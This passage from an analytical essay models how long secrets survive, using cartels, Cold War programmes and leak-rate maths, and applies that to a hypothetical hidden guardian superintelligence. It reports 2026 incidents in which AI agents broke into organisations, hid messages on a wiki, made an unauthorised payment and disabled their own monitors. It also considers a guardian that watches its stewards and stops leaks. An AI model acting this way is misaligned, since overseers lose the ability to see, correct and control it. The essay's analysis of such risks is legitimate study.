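None of these studies counts insiders, so estimating a leak rate per person requires an assumption about how many people knew. If two managers at each of five firms know about a cartel, and it has a 15 percent chance of ending each year, its leak rate is at most 16,000 per million person-years, almost 20 times the Los Alamos rate. If only a third of the endings are discoveries, as in the middle row of the table, the rate is still about six times that of Los Alamos. Some cartels are discovered without a leak, when customers notice suspicious prices and complain or when a company finds evidence in the files of a business it has just bought, as the Swiss chemicals firm Clariant did.

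Price-fixing cartels had few insiders, but that evidently did not protect them very well. Each member gains by secretly undercutting the others, so members have reasons to distrust one another that the staff of Bletchley Park did not have.

### What leniency did to the incentive to confess

Many competition authorities now promise that the first cartel member to confess will escape all or most of its punishment. Before they offered this, confessing exposed a firm to a fine.

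The effect depends on whether the cartel is still making money. Suppose two firms each face a fine of $100 million and a 10 percent chance of being caught if both stay silent. The first to confess pays nothing, and if both confess, each has an even chance of being first. If their cartel has already collapsed, confessing is better for each firm whatever the other does. It cuts the average fine from $10 million to nothing if the other firm stays silent, and from $100 million to $50 million if the other confesses.

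If the cartel is still running and is worth another $30 million to each firm, silence is the better choice as long as each firm puts the chance that the other will confess below about 29 percent. Above that, both do better to confess quickly. A profitable cartel can therefore survive a leniency programme if its members trust each other, but a rumour that one of them is about to confess can be enough to end it.

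Harrington and Wei make the same distinction between active and collapsed cartels. They note that, with full leniency and no prospect of colluding again, members of every collapsing cartel would race to confess. Leniency would then expose many more cartels without necessarily ending any of them sooner.

Levenstein and Suslow, in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that a stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on when cartels broke up. Park and colleagues found that leniency made detection more likely. A programme that mostly collects confessions from cartels that have already broken up would produce both results. Ormosi thought that cooperation between European and American authorities had increased detection more than leniency had.

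### Five secrets of different sizes

Espionage cases and cartels are numerous enough to study statistically, unlike large state secrets. The five state secrets below were chosen to differ in size and fate, and all of them came out, so nobody can calculate a general leak rate from them. The numbers of insiders are order-of-magnitude guesses.

| Secret | Began | Became public | Insiders | How it came out | Did rivals know earlier? |
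|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ's invention of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1997 | Dozens | Authorised disclosure | Outsiders had published the same methods by 1977 |
| CIA and BND ownership of Crypto AG | 1970 | 2020 | Perhaps hundreds | Leaked internal histories | Iran suspected rigged machines by 1992 |
| Project Azorian | 1969 | 1975 | Hundreds or more | Press reports after a burglary | Soviet ships watched, but apparently did not guess |
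| National Reconnaissance Office | 1961 | 1971; admitted in 1992 | Thousands | Press reports, then authorised disclosure | Moscow knew about the satellites |
| Biopreparat | Early 1970s | 1992 | Thousands, in a workforce of 30,000 or more | Defectors, then official admission | Britain and the United States knew from 1989 |

Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that it was possible, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods by 1974. American academics then invented the same methods independently and became famous for them. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work to the public until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

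Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970 and had many of the machines weakened so that the two agencies could read customers' messages. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. Project Azorian was the CIA's attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific, using a ship supposedly built to mine the seabed for the billionaire Howard Hughes. The US government classified the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran its spy satellites. Biopreparat developed biological weapons for the Soviet Union while posing as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

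### Why some of them lasted longer

How long these secrets lasted depended on more than the number of people who knew them. Azorian involved far fewer people than Biopreparat but came out much sooner. It needed an enormous ship, outside contractors and a cover story involving Howard Hughes, one of the most closely watched businessmen in America. In June 1974 burglars broke into one of Hughes's offices, and the CIA feared that they had taken a document about the project. More people learned of the project during the search for it, and the *Los Angeles Times* ran a first, garbled story in February 1975. The secret had lasted long enough for the ship to raise part of the submarine in August 1974, but exposure ended plans for a second attempt.

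The GCHQ mathematicians kept quiet for two decades while other people received credit for their discoveries. They had a strong personal reason to speak, and doing so would have caused little practical harm because the methods were already in print. They seem to have regarded the secrecy as legitimate and as part of the job, and the Official Secrets Act gave them another reason to obey.

Insiders may leave a secret programme when they stop believing the justification for it. Biopreparat ran a secret Soviet biological weapons programme, although the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 banning such weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly running a similar programme. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of one. He resigned soon afterwards and left for the United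 States in 1992. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the organisation's institutes, had already defected to Britain in 1989 while on a business trip to Paris.

Soviet penalties for treason were about as severe as possible, but they could deter only people who would still be within reach after talking. Pasechnik avoided punishment by leaving the country, and a cartel member can avoid it by confessing first. In both cases, a harsh penalty does little to deter an insider who has a safe way out. In a cartel, it even gives members more reason to confess before the others do.

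Crypto AG's owners limited the number of insiders by keeping most of the staff ignorant, but employees who didn't know the secret could still come to suspect it. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the owners, but the interrogation made him suspicious. The company paid for his release and then dismissed him, and he took his suspicions to the press. The *Baltimore Sun* published a detailed account of rigged machines in 1995. Several customers had suspended their contracts by then, but the company went on trading for more than 20 years. Like Bertrand's book on Enigma, the early reports were largely right but did not settle the matter. Proof came only when journalists obtained the agencies' own histories of the operation.

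The cases also differ in how much they needed to recruit. GCHQ could keep its discovery on file without telling anyone new. The National Reconnaissance Office had to keep hiring engineers, paying contractors and asking Congress for money. A newspaper mentioned it within ten years, and a Senate committee printed its name by mistake in 1973. Over nearly five decades, Crypto AG had to replace the few executives who knew its secret, and each time it risked choosing someone who would reveal it.

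## Do secrets last less long now than in 1945?

Most of the secrets that lasted for decades were first recorded on paper. In *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015), Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, argued that American intelligence agencies could no longer count on keeping a secret for 25 or 50 years. Swire had served on the panel that reviewed American surveillance for President Obama after Edward Snowden's disclosures.

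The half-life of a group of secrets is the time by which half of them have come out. In the basic leak model, this is about $0.69/(pN)$ years, so it falls if insiders become more willing to talk (a higher $p$) or if more people know the secret (a higher $N$).

### Three reasons to expect shorter lives

In a preview of his paper for Just Security, a national security law website, Swire put computing first. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, he needed a newspaper, and the *New York Times*'s lawyers at first advised against publishing them. WikiLeaks later showed that a leaker can put any number of files online without a newspaper's help. Cheap computing also helps outsiders combine scraps of information, as amateur astronomers do when they track spy satellites.

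Swire's second reason was a change in loyalties. Schneier's *Government Secrecy and the Generation Gap* cites the novelist Charles Stross, who explained that intelligence agencies used to recruit people early and give them jobs for life. Contractors who move between employers have less reason to be loyal. Some name classified programmes on LinkedIn when looking for work. Nobody Swire spoke to in the intelligence agencies called Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader of a big Silicon Valley company said that more than 90 percent of its employees would. The figure was one executive's guess, but the agencies need to hire the same kind of engineers.

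The third reason is that outsiders now hold much of the data the agencies want. During the Cold War, the NSA often listened from outside Soviet territory or worked with telephone monopolies such as AT&T, whose staff included people with security clearances. By 2015 the messages it wanted were spread across many companies that had no record of keeping its secrets. These companies could be small, as Instagram was when Facebook bought it in 2012, with 13 employees and 30 million users. Their staff may also object to the surveillance, because ordinary citizens use the same phones and software as the targets.

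The official number of people with clearances was about the same in 2019 as in 1983, so growth in that number can't explain a fall in the half-life of secrets since the Cold War. Some critics also blame the number itself. Schneier (2013), in *Protecting Against Leakers*, wrote that as many as 4 million people held top-secret clearance or higher, but that looks more like the total for all levels. A better explanation is how much secret material a single person can now access.

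### What one administrator could carry

Snowden was a contractor's system administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii. Chain-link fences and barbed wire surrounded the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edward Snowden shows evolution of smuggling secrets* (2013), but he took classified files out on a thumb drive. The NSA supposedly barred such drives, though emptywheel (2013), a national security blog, quotes a former official who said there were always exceptions, particularly for network administrators.

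An ordinary 64-gigabyte drive holds about 640,000 scanned pages at 100 kilobytes each. Those pages would fill 1,280 reams of paper and weigh about three tonnes, more than any clerk at Bletchley could have carried past the gate.

Easier copying lets each leaker expose many more secrets, though it doesn't make people more willing to leak. Shared computer systems also turn the people who run them into potential insiders. If 50 people work on a secret and each has a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the secret lasts 200 years on average. If 1,000 equally discreet administrators also read the files, the average falls to less than ten years.

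After Snowden's leaks, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, tried to cut system administrators by 90 percent. Schneier thought this was the right kind of defence but too late. In the example, such a cut would raise a secret's average life from under ten years to 67. The danger is smaller than in the example if most administrators never open the files.

### Have secrets' lives actually become shorter?

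Swire's preview gives examples but no figures on how long secrets lasted. Its first example is the theft of personnel records on 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, which became public in 2015. Hackers took them from outside, so the theft shows that stored data is vulnerable, but it doesn't show whether insiders have become less discreet.

In a list of exposed secrets, recent ones would seem shorter-lived even if nothing had changed, because they have had less time to come out. If every secret had a 2 percent chance of exposure each year, secrets from 1945 that had been exposed by 2025 would have lasted about 30 years on average. Those from 2010 would have lasted about seven, since none could have lasted more than 15.

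A fair test would count how many of all the secrets that began in a given year came out within, say, ten years. Scheduled declassification could identify some of those secrets, because American agencies must open their documents after 25 years unless an exception applies. A historian could sample operations from 1975 and 2000 and check how many the press had reported within a decade. The sample would still miss some of the most sensitive cases because of the exceptions.

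Without such a count, the argument depends on examples, and these are mixed. PRISM came out after about six years, but so did Project Azorian in the 1970s. Newspapers could still delay a story in the internet age. The *New York Times* held its report on warrantless wiretapping from before the 2004 election until December 2005. Crypto AG's owners kept their secret until 2020, but this is weaker evidence against Swire because people who have already kept a secret for decades are probably unusually discreet.

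Espionage figures don't show a collapse in loyalty either. Known spying by cleared Americans became rarer after the 1980s, though some recent spies may not have been caught yet. Swire was more concerned with leaks to the public, and pointed out that Cold War spies had passed secrets to the other side instead. Disillusioned insiders today may be more likely to go to the press, so secrets would reach the public sooner even if insiders betrayed them no more often than before.

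Swire's argument is most convincing for secrets stored in files on a shared network, and much weaker for secrets that a few people can keep without writing much down.

### Better monitoring of staff

Computers also make it easier to watch the people who use them. Within days of Snowden's disclosures, an unnamed official said investigators knew how many documents he had downloaded and from which server. A spy who copied a paper file in 1944 left no such record. But the NSA's records helped investigators only after Snowden had taken the files.

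*Can Technology Prevent Leaks* (2015), an essay by a law professor at Syracuse University, argues that the expected penalty for leaking is often too small to deter anyone, and looks for ways to prevent leaks without relying on the law. Technical controls also have drawbacks. Schneier estimates that requiring two people for each sensitive task can double staff costs, and limiting what employees can see may slow their work.

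OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faces the same trade-off. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian account of a Reuters report from November 2026, describes a shared code repository where employees could read technical details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access.

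In October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting an audio recorder in a conference room meant for executives. According to court documents, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel to Saudi Arabia. These are only accusations, but they illustrate a new risk. Insiders with broad access once had to know where to look, but an AI tool can now do much of the searching.

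### What AI may change for spies and leakers

Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI will make human spies more valuable. The article appeared in the CIA's journal in March 2026, but the views are his own. He mostly discusses what intelligence officers should do rather than what they are doing.

He thinks people who work on AI may have unusual motives for becoming sources, because many feel conflicted about their work. Some may want the West to beat China. Others worry that AI could destroy humanity, and would be more receptive to the argument that only the United States can ensure it is developed carefully. A language model could help an intelligence officer prepare for a meeting by studying the target's social media and suggesting what to say, which objections to expect and even what to wear. Rival services could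 use the same methods on American insiders, which would raise the rate of espionage.

AI would also make it riskier for spies to meet their handlers. Cameras, face recognition and small drones could follow a suspected intelligence officer around the clock and identify anyone he passes in the street. Mulligan doubts any system could distinguish a paper cup containing a hidden memory card from ordinary litter, but a security service could check every cup a known officer drops. It is hard to say whether easier recruitment or better surveillance would matter more.

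Automated lie detection seems less promising for screening large workforces. Mulligan cites an AI system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98 percent, screening 4 million cleared Americans once would flag about 80,000 honest people, while Herbig's database lists 138 cleared spies.

AI also makes it easier to invent secrets. A source who has lost his access could use a language model to write plausible reports and an image generator to fake the evidence. A government could hide each real telephone call from eavesdroppers among ten fake ones. Mulligan thinks a human source could help identify the real calls.

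The same doubts could protect a secret from a genuine leaker, because the people keeping it could dismiss authentic documents as forgeries. But they cannot easily call a document fake while hunting for the person who took it. The official who said that investigators knew which server Snowden had copied from also confirmed that the leak was real.

### How long AI companies' incidents stayed unpublished in 2026

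Mulligan's list of subjects that intelligence officers should ask about includes incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. Several developers had such incidents in 2026, mostly while testing or training agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Most of the dates below come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

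| Incident | Happened | Became public | Delay | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April | 30 July | Three to four months | Anthropic found it in a review and disclosed it |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | From May | 4 September | About four months | Outside researchers found it |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies | May | 18 September | About four months | Google confirmed it after a press inquiry |
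| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days | Australia's prime minister announced it |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company | July | 21 July | About a week | Hugging Face detected it, then OpenAI took responsibility |
| Anthropic's Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days | Anthropic disclosed it |
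| Two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened their monitoring | 3 and 6 October | 20 October | 17 and 14 days | OpenAI disclosed it |

These delays mostly do not measure how long insiders kept quiet. Anthropic found its three break-ins only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, so its staff could not have leaked them earlier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a similar pattern at OpenAI, whose public list had 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI learned of three of the four newest entries only in August or September.

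In one case, a model made an unauthorised payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online. OpenAI discovered this in September and published it in mid-October. That was about 16 weeks after the payment, but anyone at OpenAI who knew about it had kept quiet for at most about six weeks.

Google's case is harder to classify because the *Wall Street Journal* asked about the hacks before Google disclosed them. An insider may have tipped off the newspaper, but a reporter could also have found the story another way. Irregular, an outside company, had run the tests for both Google and Meta, so some of the people who could have talked did not work for the developers. In Australia, the Medicare incident became public through an official announcement rather than a leak. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it after a telephone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,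 and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

The German wiki is the clearest case involving a leak. Reuters reported that two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour in late August. Reuters's sources also said that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks and kept silent, according to Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*.

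If 50 people at OpenAI had known the secret for six weeks before someone talked, that would be one leak in about six person-years, roughly 200 times the Los Alamos rate. But the 50 people and the six weeks are both guesses, and the sources may have talked only because Reuters already had the story.

OpenAI's staff may not have thought of the wiki incident as a secret. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had largely treated misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that its developers did not intend, as a research question to cover in technical publications. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports. The October incidents then came out much faster, as CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports. Part of that speed-up may be an illusion,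 because any October incident that takes OpenAI months to discover could not have been reported by then.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company had recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is over four times the number on its public list a month earlier, though the two counts may use different definitions. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. A company spokesman told the Associated Press that its effort to understand and address such behaviour had been "extensive and transparent". If the case produces a full list showing when staff discovered each incident, researchers could begin to measure how long staff kept quiet.

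## How long could human stewards keep quiet about a hidden guardian AI?

The AI companies' incidents of 2026 stayed unpublished for weeks or months, but a guardian overseen only by its stewards would have to stay hidden for as long as it ran. The calculations below assume that such a guardian already exists and that one leak that people believe would end the secret.

The closest published scenario is the "protector god" that Tegmark describes in *Life 3.0* (2017). It improves people's lives through interventions small enough to pass for luck. He suggests that if it had existed in the 1930s, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. He compares it to the "Nanny AI" proposed by AI researcher Ben Goertzel, except that the protector god stays hidden.

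Tegmark's protector god has no human stewards who could leak its existence. In that scenario, the people who built the AI cede control to it, and it eventually hides and erases everyone's knowledge that it exists. In another of his scenarios, the "enslaved god", humans confine a superintelligence and decide how to use it. A guardian known only to its stewards would combine the protector god's secrecy with the enslaved god's human overseers, who could talk.

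### Medians from 19 months to 17,000 years

In the basic leak model, a secret held by $N$ insiders, each with a yearly leak rate of $p$, has an even chance of being exposed after about $0.69/(pN)$ years. The table gives this median time for the lowest and highest rates that Grimes estimated from exposed scandals, and for the rate at which Los Alamos staff spied for Moscow.

| Insiders | Grimes's low rate (4.09 in a million) | Grimes's high rate (2.45 in ten thousand) | Los Alamos rate (8.7 in ten thousand) |
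|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17,000 years | 283 years | 80 years |
| 50 | 3,400 years | 57 years | 16 years |
| 500 | 340 years | 5.7 years | 1.6 years |

Grimes's two rates give medians that differ by a factor of 60 for the same stewards, entirely because the leak rate is unknown. The chance that 50 insiders keep the secret for a century is 98 percent at the low rate, 29 percent at the high rate and 1 percent at the Los Alamos rate. Someone with no idea which rate is right might weight the three equally and get 43 percent, but that average doesn't show how widely the estimates differ.

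The low leak rate probably makes the estimate for the stewards too long, because Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff as insiders to PRISM, while all 50 stewards really would know the secret. If only 300 NSA staff knew about PRISM, the same method gives 50 stewards a median of 34 years before a leak, instead of 3,400. Grimes thinks that when conspiracies last, it is probably more because they have few members than because those members are unusually discreet.

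The Los Alamos column estimates how soon a rival would find out, and the public might learn nothing for decades afterwards. It assumes 2,000 insiders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists puts the laboratory's wartime peak at more than 2,500 staff. The medians would rise by 25 percent if 2,500 people had known the secret throughout, and fall by 75 percent if only 500 had. The number of spies is uncertain too. Historians had only just confirmed the fourth when Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2020) published his story, and a fifth spy would shorten every median in the column by 20 percent.

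An even chance of exposure is also a lenient standard for a secret that is never supposed to come out. If 50 stewards wanted to keep the risk below 5 percent, they would have about 250 years at the low rate, four years at the high rate and 14 months at the Los Alamos rate.

At the low rate, the stewards' organisation would probably collapse before any steward leaked the secret, so the longest medians should not be read as forecasts. Tegmark, discussing who would control an enslaved god, remarks that most organisations fall apart after years or decades and that only the Catholic Church has survived for two millennia.

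### Stewards retire but still know

Ross argued that leaks can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. Stewards would have to recruit new members, though, because a guardian that ran for a century would outlive everyone who first oversaw it.

Suppose there are 50 posts, each steward serves for ten years, and each lives for another 30 years after leaving. Five people retire every year, so in the long run there are 150 former stewards as well as the 50 in office. In general, with $n$ posts, terms of $T$ years and $R$ years of life afterwards, the number of living insiders settles at

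$$N = n\left(1 + \frac{R}{T}\right)$$

Here the group grows by five people a year and reaches 200 after 30 years, which cuts the median to a quarter. The full cut applies only once the group reaches that size, so the early years are safer.

| Leak rate | 50 insiders | 200 insiders from the start | Growing from 50 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes's low rate | 3,400 years | 850 years | 860 years |
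| Grimes's high rate | 57 years | 14 years | 25 years |
| Los Alamos rate | 16 years | 4 years | 10 years |

Longer terms would help, since only 67 insiders would be alive at any time if stewards served for 30 years and lived ten more. But longer terms would also weaken rotation, a common safeguard against officials who come to treat their power as their own, and the stewards would have more power than any official. Tegmark similarly notes that a single leader can be very efficient, but that power corrupts and succession is risky.

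The calculation assumes that former stewards leak as often as serving ones, which could be wrong in either direction. A retired steward no longer sees her colleagues every day and has time to write memoirs, as Winterbotham did. But her knowledge also goes out of date, and she may no longer have evidence to support it. If former stewards leaked at a third of the serving stewards' rate, 150 of them would add as much risk as another 50 in office, and the long-run median would fall by half instead of three quarters.

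### How many people would know at the start

The people who built the guardian would know about it before there were any stewards. Writers on secret AI development mostly expect this group to be small. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that by default the first AGI will be kept secret for some months, known only to a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff. It defines AGI as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI could be trusted.

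The essay gives no total number of insiders, but 200 is a reasonable guess for a few teams plus leadership and security. It estimates that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. Over nine months, or 150 person-years for 200 people, the risk of a leak would be below 0.1 percent at Grimes's low rate, 4 percent at his high rate and 12 percent at the Los Alamos rate. Secrecy for a few months is therefore plausible at any of these rates, but achieving it would be little evidence that the secret could last the next 40 years. AI company staff may also talk sooner than these rates imply, and OpenAI's German wiki incident is a hint of this.

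Company leaders might also choose to tell some outsiders. The AI Futures Project expects them to tell the White House, because a president who hadn't been told might respond to a whistleblower by shutting the project down, while one who was already involved would think "Traitor!" But a president and his advisers would be a new kind of insider, with rivals and memoirs to think about, and elections would replace them every four or eight years.

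*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the circle could become even smaller. The paper is about people who use AI to seize power, not benevolent guardians, but the staffing problem is similar. Once AI can do AI research by itself, a small group could develop increasingly capable models without involving anyone else. The group could also develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. Forethought thinks even one person could stage a coup this way.

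AI workers would suit a secretive employer in other ways. They never go home, and managers can monitor everything they write and easily erase their memories. With AI doing most of the work, a project would not need the hundreds of thousands of people that Groves hired.

Several things could make such a secret hard to keep. Investors or officials who pay for the computers may want to know what they are for. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company can't train a powerful AI in secret if the AI has to learn from millions of customers. Foreign intelligence services may also find out. The AI Futures Project expects China's government to do so even if the American public does not, and compares this with the Manhattan Project, which it says stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That slightly oversimplifies the history, since congressional leaders had agreed to hide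 the project's budget, but Moscow did know far more than most of Congress.

Replacing staff with AI also doesn't make them forget what they know. Suppose 200 builders knew about the guardian, did not become stewards, and were 40 years old on average. On the mortality curve that Grimes used, they would each live about another 34 years. That makes 6,800 person-years, as many as 50 serving stewards would accumulate in 136 years. The builders alone would have a 3 percent chance of exposing the guardian during their lifetimes at the low rate and an 81 percent chance at the high rate.

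Automation therefore helps most if it comes before the breakthrough. If only 30 people ever knew, the builders' lifetime risk at the high rate would fall to 22 percent.

### Candidates who say no

Recruiting for Los Alamos was extremely difficult, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, because security rules barred recruiters from telling anyone but scientific staff about the work. Most candidates already had important jobs and needed a good reason to leave them. Recruiting stewards would be harder, because candidates would have to learn that a hidden superintelligence exists before they could agree to oversee it, and those who declined would still know the secret for the rest of their lives.

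If one candidate in four refuses, filling five posts a year creates about five refusers every three years. If they each live for another 40 years, there will eventually be about 67 of them, alongside 200 serving and former stewards. The refusers are probably more likely to leak, because some will have refused because they think the whole arrangement is wrong. If they leak at ten times the stewards' rate, the 67 refusers pose more than three times the risk of all 200 stewards.

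Recruiters could reduce refusals by sounding candidates out first. They might ask what candidates think of benevolent secrecy in general, and go no further with those who dislike it. But the closer the questions come to the actual secret, the more a suspicious candidate can guess.

The next table counts all these people over the guardian's first 50 years. The assumptions are 50 posts with ten-year terms, one refusal for every three acceptances, 200 builders, and the same leak rate for everyone.

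| Insiders counted | Person-years | Chance of 50 years without a leak, low rate | High rate | Los Alamos rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving stewards | 2,500 | 99% | 54% | 11% |
| With former stewards | 7,750 | 97% | 15% | 0.1% |
| With refusers too | 9,750 | 96% | 9% | Practically zero |
| With builders too | 16,550 | 93% | 2% | Practically zero |

The people missing from the staff list account for 85 percent of the person-years. Counting them makes little difference at the low rate, but at the high rate a secret that had a better than even chance of being kept almost certainly comes out. The table also leaves out spouses and friends. If each insider confided in one other person, the number of insiders would double.

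### Why stewards might talk more readily than codebreakers

The importance of the secret is one good reason to expect a higher leak rate than in most historical cases. A steward could offer a newspaper or a foreign government perhaps the biggest revelation in history. Ross, drawing on Keeley, lists the ways insiders expose conspiracies: they carelessly leave evidence behind, blow the whistle out of moral outrage, write a book for money, or talk as part of a plea deal. A steward arrested for something unrelated, such as tax fraud, could talk for a plea deal because the secret would be by far the most valuable thing she had to offer a prosecutor.

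Moral objections would probably be stronger too. Bletchley's staff were deceiving an enemy in wartime, whereas the stewards would be deceiving everyone, including their own families, about who runs the world. They would also have to watch preventable harm, and one might have to sit beside a dying child knowing that the guardian could cure her. Tegmark's protector god withholds technology that people could not plausibly have invented themselves, and it lets some suffering happen because preventing all of it would reveal its existence. He compares this with the film *The Imitation Game*, in which the codebreakers let German submarines attack some convoys to protect their secret.

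Stewards would also disagree. The AI Futures Project lists decisions the few people in charge of an AGI would face. Should the AI always be honest, or lie for the greater good? Whose side should it take if the government and the company's leaders are in conflict? What should they do if it complains of mistreatment or claims to be sentient? People who are overruled on such questions have a reason to appeal to outsiders.

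Even rare disputes among the stewards could greatly increase the risk of a leak. Suppose they have a serious split once every 20 years on average, 20 of the 50 lose the vote, and each loser has a 2 percent chance of going public. Each split then has a 33 percent chance of causing a leak, or one leak every 60 years on average from these disputes alone. At Grimes's high rate, 50 stewards would leak once every 82 years for all reasons combined.

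The stewards could never expect to be free to talk. A Los Alamos physicist had to wait only about two years. Bletchley's recruits also swore lifelong secrecy, and most kept their word for three decades. But the stewards would have to keep silent while the guardian was still making decisions and speaking out could still change something.

### Why they might keep quiet

Careful selection of stewards is the strongest reason to expect a lower leak rate. Los Alamos took physicists with communist pasts because it needed their skills to build a bomb. A guardian would do the technical work itself, so recruiters could choose stewards almost entirely for judgement and discretion. Excluding a few talkative people can remove most of a group's risk. But recruiters would need to fill 500 posts over a century, and vetting has a poor record of identifying people who will volunteer to spy, like Hall, or lose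 faith later.

Stewards would also be more likely to keep quiet if they believed in the guardian's purpose. GCHQ's mathematicians seem to have stayed silent because they thought the secrecy was legitimate, and stewards who saw the guardian prevent a war would have a far better reason. But they would have to keep believing in it. Alibek left Biopreparat after he found that its justification was false, and a steward might lose faith just as suddenly if the guardian made a terrible mistake.

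Stewards would also have selfish reasons for silence. The AI Futures Project suggests that people who had made reckless decisions about AGI might cling to power because they feared being put on trial. The same fear would discourage a steward from confessing, at least until she suspected that a colleague was about to confess first. Grimes accepts that the leak rate probably depends on how invested insiders are in a secret, but adds that even the most committed can expose it by accident.

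A steward who did talk might not be believed. People often hear exaggerated claims about AI, and "a superintelligence secretly runs the world" already sounds like a conspiracy theory. The secret's keepers could add to the doubt by spreading false leaks, so that a true one sounded like another hoax. If only one leak in 20 convinced anyone, the secret's median lifetime with 50 stewards at the high rate would rise from 57 years to more than 1,100.

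A steward who went public would need proof. Even an astonishing scientific result would show only that someone had a very capable AI, not that the AI was steering governments. Internal correspondence or records of the guardian's work would be better evidence, but the other stewards could call them forgeries. It is hard to say how often leaks would fail for this reason. Earlier whistleblowers had described a surveillance programme to little effect before Snowden's documents convinced people of it. A guardian would leave more to document than that programme did.

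On balance, the stewards' motives seem to suggest a leak rate well above Grimes's low figure. Careful selection could offset the moral objections and disputes in one generation of stewards, but it would have to work in every later generation too. This judgement leaves out any effect the guardian itself might have.

### When the secret can protect itself

Unlike Ultra, a guardian AI could monitor the people keeping its secret. It could read its stewards' messages, notice which of them was wavering and intervene before she spoke to anyone. Persuasion might be enough. The AI Futures Project already expects companies' security teams to want AGI's help identifying employees who might be leaking. A superintelligence could probably also predict which candidates would refuse to become stewards, so recruiters could avoid telling them anything.

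Tegmark imagines much cruder methods. His "gatekeeper", a superintelligence built to stop anyone from creating another, might use tiny machines to erase researchers' memories of their progress.

Historical leak rates would not apply if a guardian AI could intervene to stop leaks. Those rates reflect both how often people tried to reveal a secret and how often others stopped them, as officials did when they cut Ultra out of McLachlan's book. The people who stopped leaks were fallible and usually knew no more about an insider's intentions than her colleagues did. If a guardian stopped 99 of every 100 leaks that would otherwise have succeeded, a median of 57 years would become 5,700. If it stopped them all, the leak rate would be zero. Records of codebreakers, spies and price-fixers can't be used to determine which figure is right, because in none of those cases could the secret itself intervene.

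The guardian might not choose silence. One designed to respect human choices might refuse to interfere with a steward who wanted to talk, or might even tell the public itself. The AI Futures Project lists, as an unresolved question, whether AIs should blow the whistle if the people in charge of them become corrupt. A guardian with a rule to do so would be the best-informed insider. Its decision to speak would depend on how its designers had written the rule and on how the stewards behaved, so it would not resemble a small yearly risk.

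Suppressing leaks would also weaken the stewards' oversight. Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history, and the ability to tell outsiders is part of that check. The AI Futures Project thinks secret development would most likely produce an AI that a small group wrongly trusted. It recommends giving at least 10,000 outside researchers access to a company's most advanced models, so that more people could notice a mistake. Fifty stewards would be less likely to notice one, and they could not warn anyone if the guardian controlled what they could say. They would then live under Tegmark's protector god like everyone else, except that they would know it existed.

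## Could outsiders find a hidden guardian without a leak?

Stewards who never talked would remove only one of the two ways the public could learn of a hidden guardian. The other is outside discovery. If it doesn't depend on what the stewards do, the two hazards simply add up. With a yearly discovery hazard of $d$, the survival probability in the basic leak model becomes

$$S(t) = e^{-(pN+d)t}$$

and the secret's median life is about $0.69/(pN+d)$ years. If $d$ is 2 percent, the median can't exceed about 35 years, however few the insiders are. The table gives medians in years for 50 insiders.

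| Leak rate | No outside discovery | 0.5% a year | 2% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No limit | 139 | 35 | 14 |
| Grimes's low rate | 3,400 | 133 | 34 | 14 |
| Grimes's high rate | 57 | 40 | 21 | 11 |
| Los Alamos rate | 16 | 14 | 11 | 7 |

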